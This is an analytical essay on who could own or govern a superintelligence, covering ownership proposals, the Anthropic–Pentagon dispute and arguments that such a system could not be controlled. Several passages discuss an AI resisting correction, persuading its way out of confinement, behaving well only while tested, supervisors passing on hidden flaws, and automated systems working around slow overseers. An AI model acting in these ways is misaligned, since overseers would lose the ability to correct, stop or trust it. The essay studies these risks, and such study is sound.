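Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best models overall. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The latest estimate, dated 3 December, is from Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the model had beaten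 GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the same lag held, an open model would match its hacking ability by about March or April 2027, and no developer could then restrict that ability to a small group of testers.

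A lag in months doesn't show how much more capable the leader is. In June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Such comparisons also miss any stronger models that companies haven't released. And publishing a model's weights doesn't let everyone run it. @IT describes Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as too large to run locally in practice, so for now the people who can run the best open models themselves are mostly those with access to a data centre.

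Governments have struggled to intervene. Less than a week after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Chinese models accounted for 63 per cent of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, up from 4.5 per cent at the start of 2025.

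A short lag makes it harder for one developer to gain unchecked power. It also gives defenders only a few months to prepare before anyone with enough computing power can use a dangerous capability. In the software model, the best use of that time would be to have the leading AI find and fix flaws before people can use an equally good open model to find them. This could work well for software, but a few months would be far too short to install air filters in most of the world's buildings.

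### If one developer pulls ahead

Mutual checking depends on the rivals being roughly equal, and a lead of a few months could grow quickly once AI speeds up AI research. In the software model, if a leader finds all 100 flaws and its rival finds only 50, the leader has 50 ways into the rival's systems and the rival has none into the leader's. If the rival finds 90, the leader still has 10. The leader's superior ability stops mattering only when the rival has found them all. A balance could therefore survive a large lead where defence can be nearly complete, but not where the leader keeps discovering kinds of attack that its rivals don't know exist.

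Outsiders might not notice that the balance of power had been lost. If the leading developer stopped releasing its best systems, open models could keep catching up with its last public version, so their published lag behind the leader would look short while the real lag grew.

The weaker developers could respond by pooling their computing power and research. This might keep the leader in check if they acted early, they trusted one another, and the leader did not persuade any of them to change sides. A balance between governments might last longer than one between companies because nuclear states would still have their deterrent. But the fear of losing it could lead one of them to strike first.

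## Company, state or coalition as the holder

Choosing between one holder and several leaves open who would own the system, whose votes would count and who could switch it off. Three proposals address these questions, and all assume that the system would follow instructions. Leopold Aschenbrenner supports a project run by the American government. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to private companies and let people worldwide buy their shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network.

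| | National project | Open Global Investment | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The American state, or contractors working for it | Shareholders in many countries | Governments and outside investors, with 52% for the United States |
| Who votes | Americans, indirectly, by electing the president and Congress | Shareholders, some with far more votes per share than others | Governments only, according to their stakes |
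| Who can stop it | The president, or Congress by withholding money | The host government, and perhaps a group of foreign governments | The leaders of the founding countries |
| How it could fail | The president abuses it, or excluded countries race against it | The host government seizes it, or a few insiders control the votes | The United States takes over the data centres, or the members act too slowly |

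### A national project

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories and cloud providers might agree, under some pressure, to merge their work into a joint venture with the state, so he doesn't think the government needs to nationalise them outright. Their relationship with the government would be much like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. The companies could keep their shareholders, but the president would have the final say. Aschenbrenner prefers this to leaving a private chief executive in charge, because the government has a chain of command, courts and a constitution. He would bring close allies into the project and offer other countries its peaceful benefits if they gave up building a superintelligence themselves.

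Bostrom objects that a US national project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere, even if every American had an equal say in it. Americans might have little say either. Even the vice-president, Harry Truman, learned of the Manhattan Project only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

Forethought concedes that a coalition would be more bureaucratic than a purely American project and might find it harder to keep secrets. But the president would direct an American project and also have the easiest means of stopping it, so that power would be no protection against a president who wanted to abuse the project. Congress could refuse to fund it, but only if enough members knew what the money was for.

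### Selling shares to the world

In one version of Bostrom's model, a single "AGI Corp" would be a publicly traded American company. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments could all buy shares, perhaps with a 20 per cent limit for any one country. Even rivals of the United States could invest, which would give them a little less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Bostrom trusts existing property and company law more than institutions designed in a hurry for AGI. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

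He compares his model with a national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts the coefficient for the world's shares at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For a national project it would be about 0.96, even if all Americans owned equal parts of it, because everybody else would own nothing. Poor people would still have very little influence over AGI Corp, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

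This comparison is better evidence about profits than about power. Bostrom would allow some shares to carry more votes than others, for example 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. Founders could then run the company while the public collected dividends. Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profits widely, but he notes that fear of losing control is one reason AI companies have stayed private.

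The American government could still ban a product or halt development until the company met a safety standard. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. But the temptation to break this promise would grow with the AI's power. Bostrom hopes influential American shareholders would oppose a seizure. He would also put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in retaliation.

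He adds a technical safeguard, in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while they kept receiving signed messages from enough of these countries. If the minimum were four countries out of nine, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines, so no single government could coerce the company by threatening a shutdown.

Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a fast intelligence explosion. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government representatives inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. The more closely the company and the government worked together, the more the company would resemble a national project. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he expects people may need to rethink government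 altogether.

In June 2025 Bostrom thought that the AI industry already roughly fitted his model. Alphabet and Meta, for example, were publicly traded, although small groups controlled both. Anthropic has since gone public too, listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raising $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A listing lets far more people share in the profits, but it spreads control only if the new shares carry enough votes.

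### A coalition modelled on Intelsat

Forethought tentatively considers an international project the most desirable of the feasible options, though it presents its plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The plan excludes Taiwan from the founders because this might make China more willing to join later. Forethought admits that this small group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world.

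The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would be shared among all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries and private investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership, but companies and individuals would have no votes.

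Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including what values and rules to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these, because all the other countries together would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. To pass one, it would need nearly 15 percentage points of the vote from other countries, roughly the combined share of the other eight founders.

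The voting rules have a weakness, however. Shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale and those shares were left out of the count, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 per cent to two-thirds (52 of the remaining 78). The only restraint on the United States in major decisions would then be the requirement that six founders agree, which the draft treaty attached to the plan omits.

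Forethought also proposes physical limits to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has built AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that at least six founders would have to agree to unlock them.

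The switches work differently from Bostrom's keys. If any one leader could use them, New Zealand could stop the whole project, or blackmail the other founders by threatening to. Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than a running one, because ordinary computers have to decrypt a model before they can use it. Once the founders had unlocked it, American soldiers could seize a working copy in an American data centre and disconnect the switches there. The other founders could still deprive the United States of half the computing power by shutting down the data centres on their own territory, but they could not easily undo the takeover.

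Members would also agree not to train large models outside the project without its approval. The project would pay one or more companies to train models perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise build. Forethought hopes this would put the project far enough ahead to pause for a few months at dangerous moments. Countries that stayed out but stopped training large models would receive cheap, restricted access and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all trade in AI. The plan therefore forbids competition with the project, whereas some other proposals would forbid everyone to build a superintelligence.

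It isn't obvious why the United States would agree. Forethought points out that the country would gain a monopoly that it largely controlled, along with foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or build a rival project. These threats look improbable today, but Forethought thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed that superintelligence was near and they might lose all power to whoever built it.

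Rivals could still build their own systems. Bostrom recalls that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries answered Intelsat with their own network, Intersputnik. A project run by the United Nations would include more countries and have more legitimacy, but it could be harder to agree on and would be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom also doubts that such a project could keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

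### If the first project became a world government

The rules of such a project might eventually matter far beyond AI research. In *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, even if nobody intended it.

Their argument assumes that alignment is possible. Somebody would have to decide what the AI should do when its written principles were unclear, and whether to change those principles. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would control the AI and the systems that came after it. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. Unless others intervened quickly, the board would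 decide what happened to the world, including whether to give power back.

MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim this will happen. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, how much of it takes place inside one project, and who runs that project. A government could take over a company that was becoming too powerful, and other countries could threaten a single government with war or cut off its supply of chip-making equipment. A coalition that included the whole supply chain would have less to fear from outsiders, so the arrangement MacAskill and Hadshar prefer would also be the hardest to stop from outside. They rely on the coalition's members to restrain one another, since the rest could oppose any government that turned authoritarian.

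They want a coalition of democracies partly because public support for democracy varies between countries. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens matters much more than going from there to eight billion people, though people outside the coalition may not find this persuasive.

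They think the rules should be temporary because nobody yet knows how to govern a world with superintelligence well, and people would do a better job of working that out after more thought and with help from AI. Intelsat also began under interim rules that its members later renegotiated. The draft treaty for the AGI project would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

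Each country's share of the votes would stay fixed in the meantime. If every person had a vote, a country could gain power by increasing its population, and digital people might multiply very quickly. If every country had one vote, around a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

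A deadline is useful only if somebody can enforce it. Countries that disliked Intelsat's terms could launch their own satellites, and several did. But members of the AGI project would have given up training their own advanced models, so they would have much less to bargain with. The United States could also block any new terms, because amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. If the talks failed, the temporary rules might stay in force.

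### Two rules for any holder

In June 2026, Cotra proposed limits that don't depend on choosing the right owner. She worried that one company might get so far ahead that the police and the army would have to rely on its AI to protect against that same AI. Keeping several companies level would help, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to work on alignment.

One of her rules would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would make it harder for a small group to keep the best AI for itself, which is one route to a coup. But the rule conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals. Under a strict version, OpenAI would have to sell the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to everyone or give up using them. Even with equal access to a model, a company could use most of its chips to run copies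 for its own research and leave customers to share the rest.

The other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. The rule would protect a state from a company better than it would protect citizens from the state, because a government can change the law or insist on its own interpretation. Forethought's draft treaty addresses this problem more directly by suggesting that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

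Cotra says that a third party would have to check compliance with both rules. A reader of her post thought the American government would more likely nationalise the companies, partly or fully, and decide for itself what their models should obey. The same checks would then have to apply to the government.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 raised the related question of whether a model should do everything the law allows or only what its maker accepts. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's Claude models when it insisted in September 2025 that they be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of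 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military should make operational decisions but said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

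Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. WFMD, an American radio station, reported his statement along with President Trump's vow never to let a "woke company" "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". In public, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could forbid it. Cotra's rule that models should obey the law would probably have favoured the department, because Anthropic wanted limits that didn't depend on what the law allowed.

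The government responded on 27 February and 3 March 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

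Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had issued designations under two different laws. It won in California in August, when the judge found that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out about AI. She called the government's evidence "slim". The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges thought that having courts manage how the department obtained AI during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

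On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

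That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since every developer shapes how its models behave. Anthropic made a similar objection when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, complaining that a law meant for hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

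So far neither side has had the final say over the model. The department could stop using Claude but could not make Anthropic remove its limits, and Anthropic could keep them only by losing the department as a customer. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Each could manage without the other because Anthropic had many other customers and the department had other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. If one company had the only superintelligence, the department would have to accept the company's terms, do without the system or seize it.

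The case gives Bostrom's foreign investors mixed evidence about whether they can trust American promises. The government didn't try to nationalise Anthropic, and one court protected the company from retaliation. But officials seriously damaged the company over a disagreement about terms of use, and the technology was then worth much less than a superintelligence would be.

### The White House accord

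Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

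As Görgen objected, the accord leaves the companies to check themselves. If an auditor found that a chief executive had secretly trained a model to obey him, the board could dismiss the executive or keep the finding to itself. Auditors could in principle provide the outside checks that Cotra's rules need, but to do so reliably they would have to report to someone the chief executive could neither dismiss nor persuade to stay silent.

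## The argument that nobody would control it

Bostrom's keys, Forethought's voting rules and the auditors in the White House accord would all restrain the people who give a superintelligence its orders. They would do little about a system that had stopped taking orders. Some researchers expect a superintelligence to be like that, and they conclude that the dispute about its holder rests on a mistake. Their argument has three steps:

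1. Asking who should control a superintelligence presupposes that somebody can control it.
2. With the methods anyone can now foresee, nobody could.
3. Whoever builds a superintelligence will therefore not hold it, so choosing the builder does not choose a holder.

The idea is older than today's AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes an earlier writer who thought the military might control an ultra-intelligent machine at first but warned that "the servant can become the master".

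The first step is close to a definition, and the third follows easily from the other two, so most of the dispute is about the second. People who accept the argument often add that it makes no difference who builds the system, but the three steps do not establish this.

### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

*Control Inversion* (2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. It is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

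Someone can have one of these without the others, as when a technician cuts the power to a machine he doesn't understand. But understanding supports the rest, because a person who can't tell that a decision is bad has no reason to override it. Since the definition requires all five, Aguirre can conclude that meaningful control is missing if even one fails. This makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because someone who had lost track of the system's reasoning but kept a working off switch would still have considerable power over it. However, he intends his three arguments to show that much more than understanding would be lost.

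The first is that control is adversarial, because a system with goals of its own has a reason to resist correction, as Alexander argued about software patches. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares such a system to companies that seek profit and also end up seeking political influence and secrecy, because both help them make money. He thinks people trying to restrain the system would lose, whatever restrictions they started with, because it would be faster and better at strategy than they were.

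In his second argument, Aguirre instead assumes that the system is perfectly aligned with its owner. He compares the owner to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of his own fast-growing company. If the executive slept for eight hours, 400 hours, or more than two weeks, would pass for his staff. If he spent an hour on a proposal, they would wait more than two days for the answer. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the employees mean well but gradually find ways around him so that the company can work at its own pace.

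The executive is slow, but he is at least as clever as his staff. In another comparison, Aguirre removes that advantage by asking the reader to imagine being a newly created AGI, loyally committed to carrying out the will of a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and it can answer one question a week. The AGI would have to make most decisions on its own judgement, and it is hard to see how the fern would be in charge.

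The third argument concerns the conditions in which companies and governments are developing AI, which Aguirre says include competitive races, economic pressure to delegate and the chance that systems will spread by themselves. A commander whose enemy lets AI run the battle would fall behind if he checked every order from his own AI, and because its advice keeps turning out to be good, he ends up just approving it. Aguirre sees four ways for a race to end: somebody stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a side that seemed about to win would invite attack, and that racers who arrived together would have had no time for the careful work that control requires.

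The three arguments support one another more than Aguirre's summary suggests. The slow executive could stay in charge by ordering his company to wait for his approval, but it would then work at his speed, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a fast company. So speed alone doesn't make control impossible, and the third argument is needed to explain why nobody would give up the benefits of speed to keep control. The fern's problem is harder to solve, because more time wouldn't help it understand the question.

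Aguirre also concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be technically possible in theory, through formally verified systems (systems whose behaviour people can prove mathematically) that developers expanded slowly and with extreme care. He thinks developers would have to reverse nearly all their present priorities to do this. He also says that the first builder would not control or possess the system "for long if at all", so he allows that the builder might control it briefly at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) is blunter, presenting the paper as a correction to the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth.

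Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called the analogy of the slow executive "quite persuasive". He thought such arguments were getting harder to rebut because behaviour that Aguirre and others had warned about for years was now appearing in ordinary AI systems. But his reason supports the first argument much better than the second, which is about a gap in speed and understanding that doesn't exist yet.

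### Yampolskiy's claim of impossibility

Yampolskiy goes further than Aguirre. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Yampolskiy and Hunt (2023) write that if AI becomes able to improve itself, the control problem is demonstrably unsolvable. They think controlling a system requires explaining its choices, predicting them, and verifying the explanations and predictions. Nobody can explain why present AI systems produce a particular output. Even someone who knew a superintelligence's goals couldn't predict exactly what it would do without being about as intelligent as it was. Without explanations or predictions, there is nothing to verify. People could hope only for some probability of being right, which Yampolskiy and Hunt consider unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

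The argument is weakest where it assumes that controlling a system requires predicting what it will do. A beginner can't predict the moves of a good chess program, but he knows it will not move a bishop like a knight, because the software's rules prevent it. Control requires knowing only that a system will stay within certain limits, not what it will do inside them. Yampolskiy and Hunt would reply that a superintelligence would get around the limits. It would have copies in many places, so nobody would know what to unplug, and it would have anticipated the attempt. This may well be true, but it is a forecast about a contest between people and a machine, and so less certain than a proof.

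Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more careful claim that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. If it models the passenger's intentions, it guesses that he wants a toilet and drives to the next service station. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes him to a gym because it thinks he needs the exercise.

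The passenger becomes safer from his own badly phrased orders along this scale until the last case, but he also decides less. Yampolskiy thinks neither end is acceptable. He considers explicit control dangerous and, strictly speaking, impossible, since no system can obey the order "disobey me". *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* summarises his view that delegated control is no control at all. He also criticises an old proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and had grown wiser together. He thinks this would replace humanity's actual wishes with those of some other group.

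The paradoxical order proves very little, because no human employee could obey it either, and employers still manage their employees well enough. The trade-off between the middle two kinds is more serious, because it implies that a holder who wants a system to interpret his wishes sensibly must let it make some decisions.

A different impossibility result comes from computer science. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) consider a checker that could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P finishes. A checker that was always right about harm could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program,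 so a checker that is always right can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must judge every possible program. Developers could run only the kinds of programs they know how to check, though this would mean rejecting some harmless systems. Aguirre proposes roughly this approach, using formal verification, and whether anyone can build a superintelligence that way is an open engineering question. Present systems are very different, because they consist mainly of enormous collections of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read.

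### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focus more on what a superintelligence would want than on whether people could restrain it. Developers train an AI by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as "grown" instead of "crafted", a contrast Soares also discussed in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). This process selects for good behaviour during training but doesn't let anyone choose the drives that produce it.

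Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar was a scarce source of energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. The taste served evolution's "goal" only until people had the technology to satisfy it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange preferences, which would match its makers' wishes only while its options were limited. In their view, it would have little reason to keep people alive, since people would be using resources it could use and might build a rival.

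They add that engineers usually learn from failures, such as rockets that explode, but nobody would be left to learn from the first superintelligence that got loose. Confining it wouldn't help much, because somebody has to read its answers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's older argument that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human mind could probably persuade that person, through text alone, to let it out.

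The analogy with evolution has a weakness. Developers can test a model for unwanted drives and retrain it, whereas evolution had no foresight and couldn't inspect what it was producing. But testing helps only if developers can detect the drives, and a model that understood the test might behave well only for as long as it had to.

Aguirre, Yampolskiy, and Yudkowsky and Soares are often quoted together, but different discoveries would answer them.

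| | Aguirre | Yampolskiy | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why control fails | The system is too fast and too deep for its overseers, and races discourage caution | Nobody can explain, predict and verify what it does | Training produces goals that nobody chose |
| Would alignment solve the problem? | No, an aligned system would still leave its owner with little real say | He thinks alignment is itself unsolvable | Largely, but nobody knows how to do it |
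| Could better methods help? | Perhaps, with formal verification and great patience | Only to make AI safer, never fully controlled | Yes, with a much deeper understanding of AI |
| Result if somebody builds it | The future belongs to the AI, which may or may not treat people well | At best, it ignores people | Everyone dies |

If researchers found a reliable way to give an AI the goals they intended, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would lose its main premise, but Aguirre's second argument, the comparison to a fern, would be unaffected. That argument most directly threatens the proposals for a holder, because Aguirre grants the intent alignment those proposals rely on and still denies that the holder would be in charge.

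### Whether control must be complete

One objection to the first step is that asking who should control a system does not presuppose complete control, because control is rarely all or nothing. A minister controls a department even though he could not read all its files in a lifetime. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, and they cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's observation that it can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile. They also discuss a writer who thinks people should want limited but considerable control over AI. On this view, it makes sense to ask who should control an AI as long as some candidate would have a useful amount of control.

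The minister is a comforting example partly because his officials are people. They need their salaries, they can go to prison, and outside critics have similar enough expertise to catch them out. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a related point about the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that citizens should be able to contest the power over them. To contest a decision, they have to be able to tell that it was arbitrary, which requires powers of understanding roughly comparable to the decision-maker's. The overseers of a superintelligence might have a legal right to object but be unable to recognise any grounds for objecting.

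Sienicki and Sienicki offer a more practical standard. They regard control as a property of the whole arrangement around a system, including limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses, and they don't think a person has to approve every action. But somebody must still be able to restrain the behaviour that matters when conditions change, which requires enough information, enough time and a workable way to stop it. An organisation might keep the authority to shut down an AI that ran its hospitals but have no acceptable way to run them afterwards. It would still have some control, though perhaps too little to matter when it needed to shut the AI down.

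Because control comes in degrees, the first step of the argument is weaker, but the problem remains. The question becomes whether anyone could control enough of a superintelligence. The mootness argument needs only the claim that no one could, which is easier to defend than Yampolskiy's claim that no one could ever control all of it.

### Supervising one AI with another

The most important technical objection to the second step is that people wouldn't have to supervise a superintelligence alone. They could use a weaker AI they trusted to check a stronger one, then use the stronger one to check the next. The interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* describes this as part of the leading companies' plans, which are broadly similar. The companies intend to train models to have good character, use increasingly capable AIs to supervise other AIs, and monitor them closely.

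There is some evidence that oversight can work. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* reports that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models. It also reports that researchers can now pick out patterns of activity inside commercial models that correspond to particular concepts. But picking out these patterns is not enough to explain why a model made a decision.

Errors can pass along a chain of supervisors. If each step from one generation to the next had a 95 per cent chance of preserving control, independently of the others, the chance of preserving it through ten steps would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance over all ten steps, each would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration. The chain would be safer than this if later checks caught earlier mistakes, but a supervisor with a hidden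 flaw might deliberately pass it on, which would make every later check useless.

Irving has been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Reed's (2026) summary, he thinks the companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. At that point, a human can no longer check the supervisor's verdict directly.

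A second objection is that even a system that could outthink everybody couldn't escape human control by thinking alone. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that significant technical breakthroughs require experiments, which take a minimum amount of time however clever the experimenter is. A superintelligence would also need people to give it machinery, laboratories and permissions. If several people had to authorise such a transfer, or somebody had to turn a physical key, even a system that could manipulate individuals would face delays it couldn't avoid by reasoning. The paper adds that these delays would hold back a superintelligence more than a slower agent, because it loses so little time elsewhere.

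This answers the problem of the slow executive fairly well, in effect by making the company wait. But the paper acknowledges that its safeguards can't stop a system that gets past them and acts before anyone can respond, and says that this is typical of purely digital settings such as fast financial transfers or changes to cloud computing. AI already works in those settings. The proposal also relies on companies and armies keeping the delays in place when a competitor removes them, which is again the problem of Aguirre's race.

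Some people object, correctly, that "not with foreseeable methods" doesn't mean "never". Of the writers compared above, only Yampolskiy needs to deny this. If methods improved enough before anyone built a superintelligence, the second step would become false, and who should control it would be a live question again. If somebody builds one first, a solution that would have come thirty years later doesn't help them. The objection is therefore at least as much a reason to delay as a reason to be confident.

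### An AI that nobody needs to control

Others accept that nobody would control a superintelligence but deny that this would be a disaster. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argues in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares Beyond Control and Steering* that trying to control and steer AI is a flawed approach. He wants developers to create systems that genuinely care about people and can refuse harmful requests. Even Aguirre concedes that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be good for humans to live in, but he objects that it would no longer be theirs.

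Chin and colleagues make a more modest version of this point. They use "control" in a broad sense, in which people might keep control of what they care about, such as food or friendship, without directly controlling the AI. Similarly, a child in a good family has little power over his parents but still gets most of what he needs.

If the AI's idea of caring turned out slightly wrong, people could correct it only if the AI was willing to listen. Developers would also have to know that it cared before they gave up the power to stop it, and telling real concern from a convincing imitation is the same problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Under this approach nobody has to hold control, but the AI must still be aligned, and developers would need more confidence in its alignment than if they kept an off switch.

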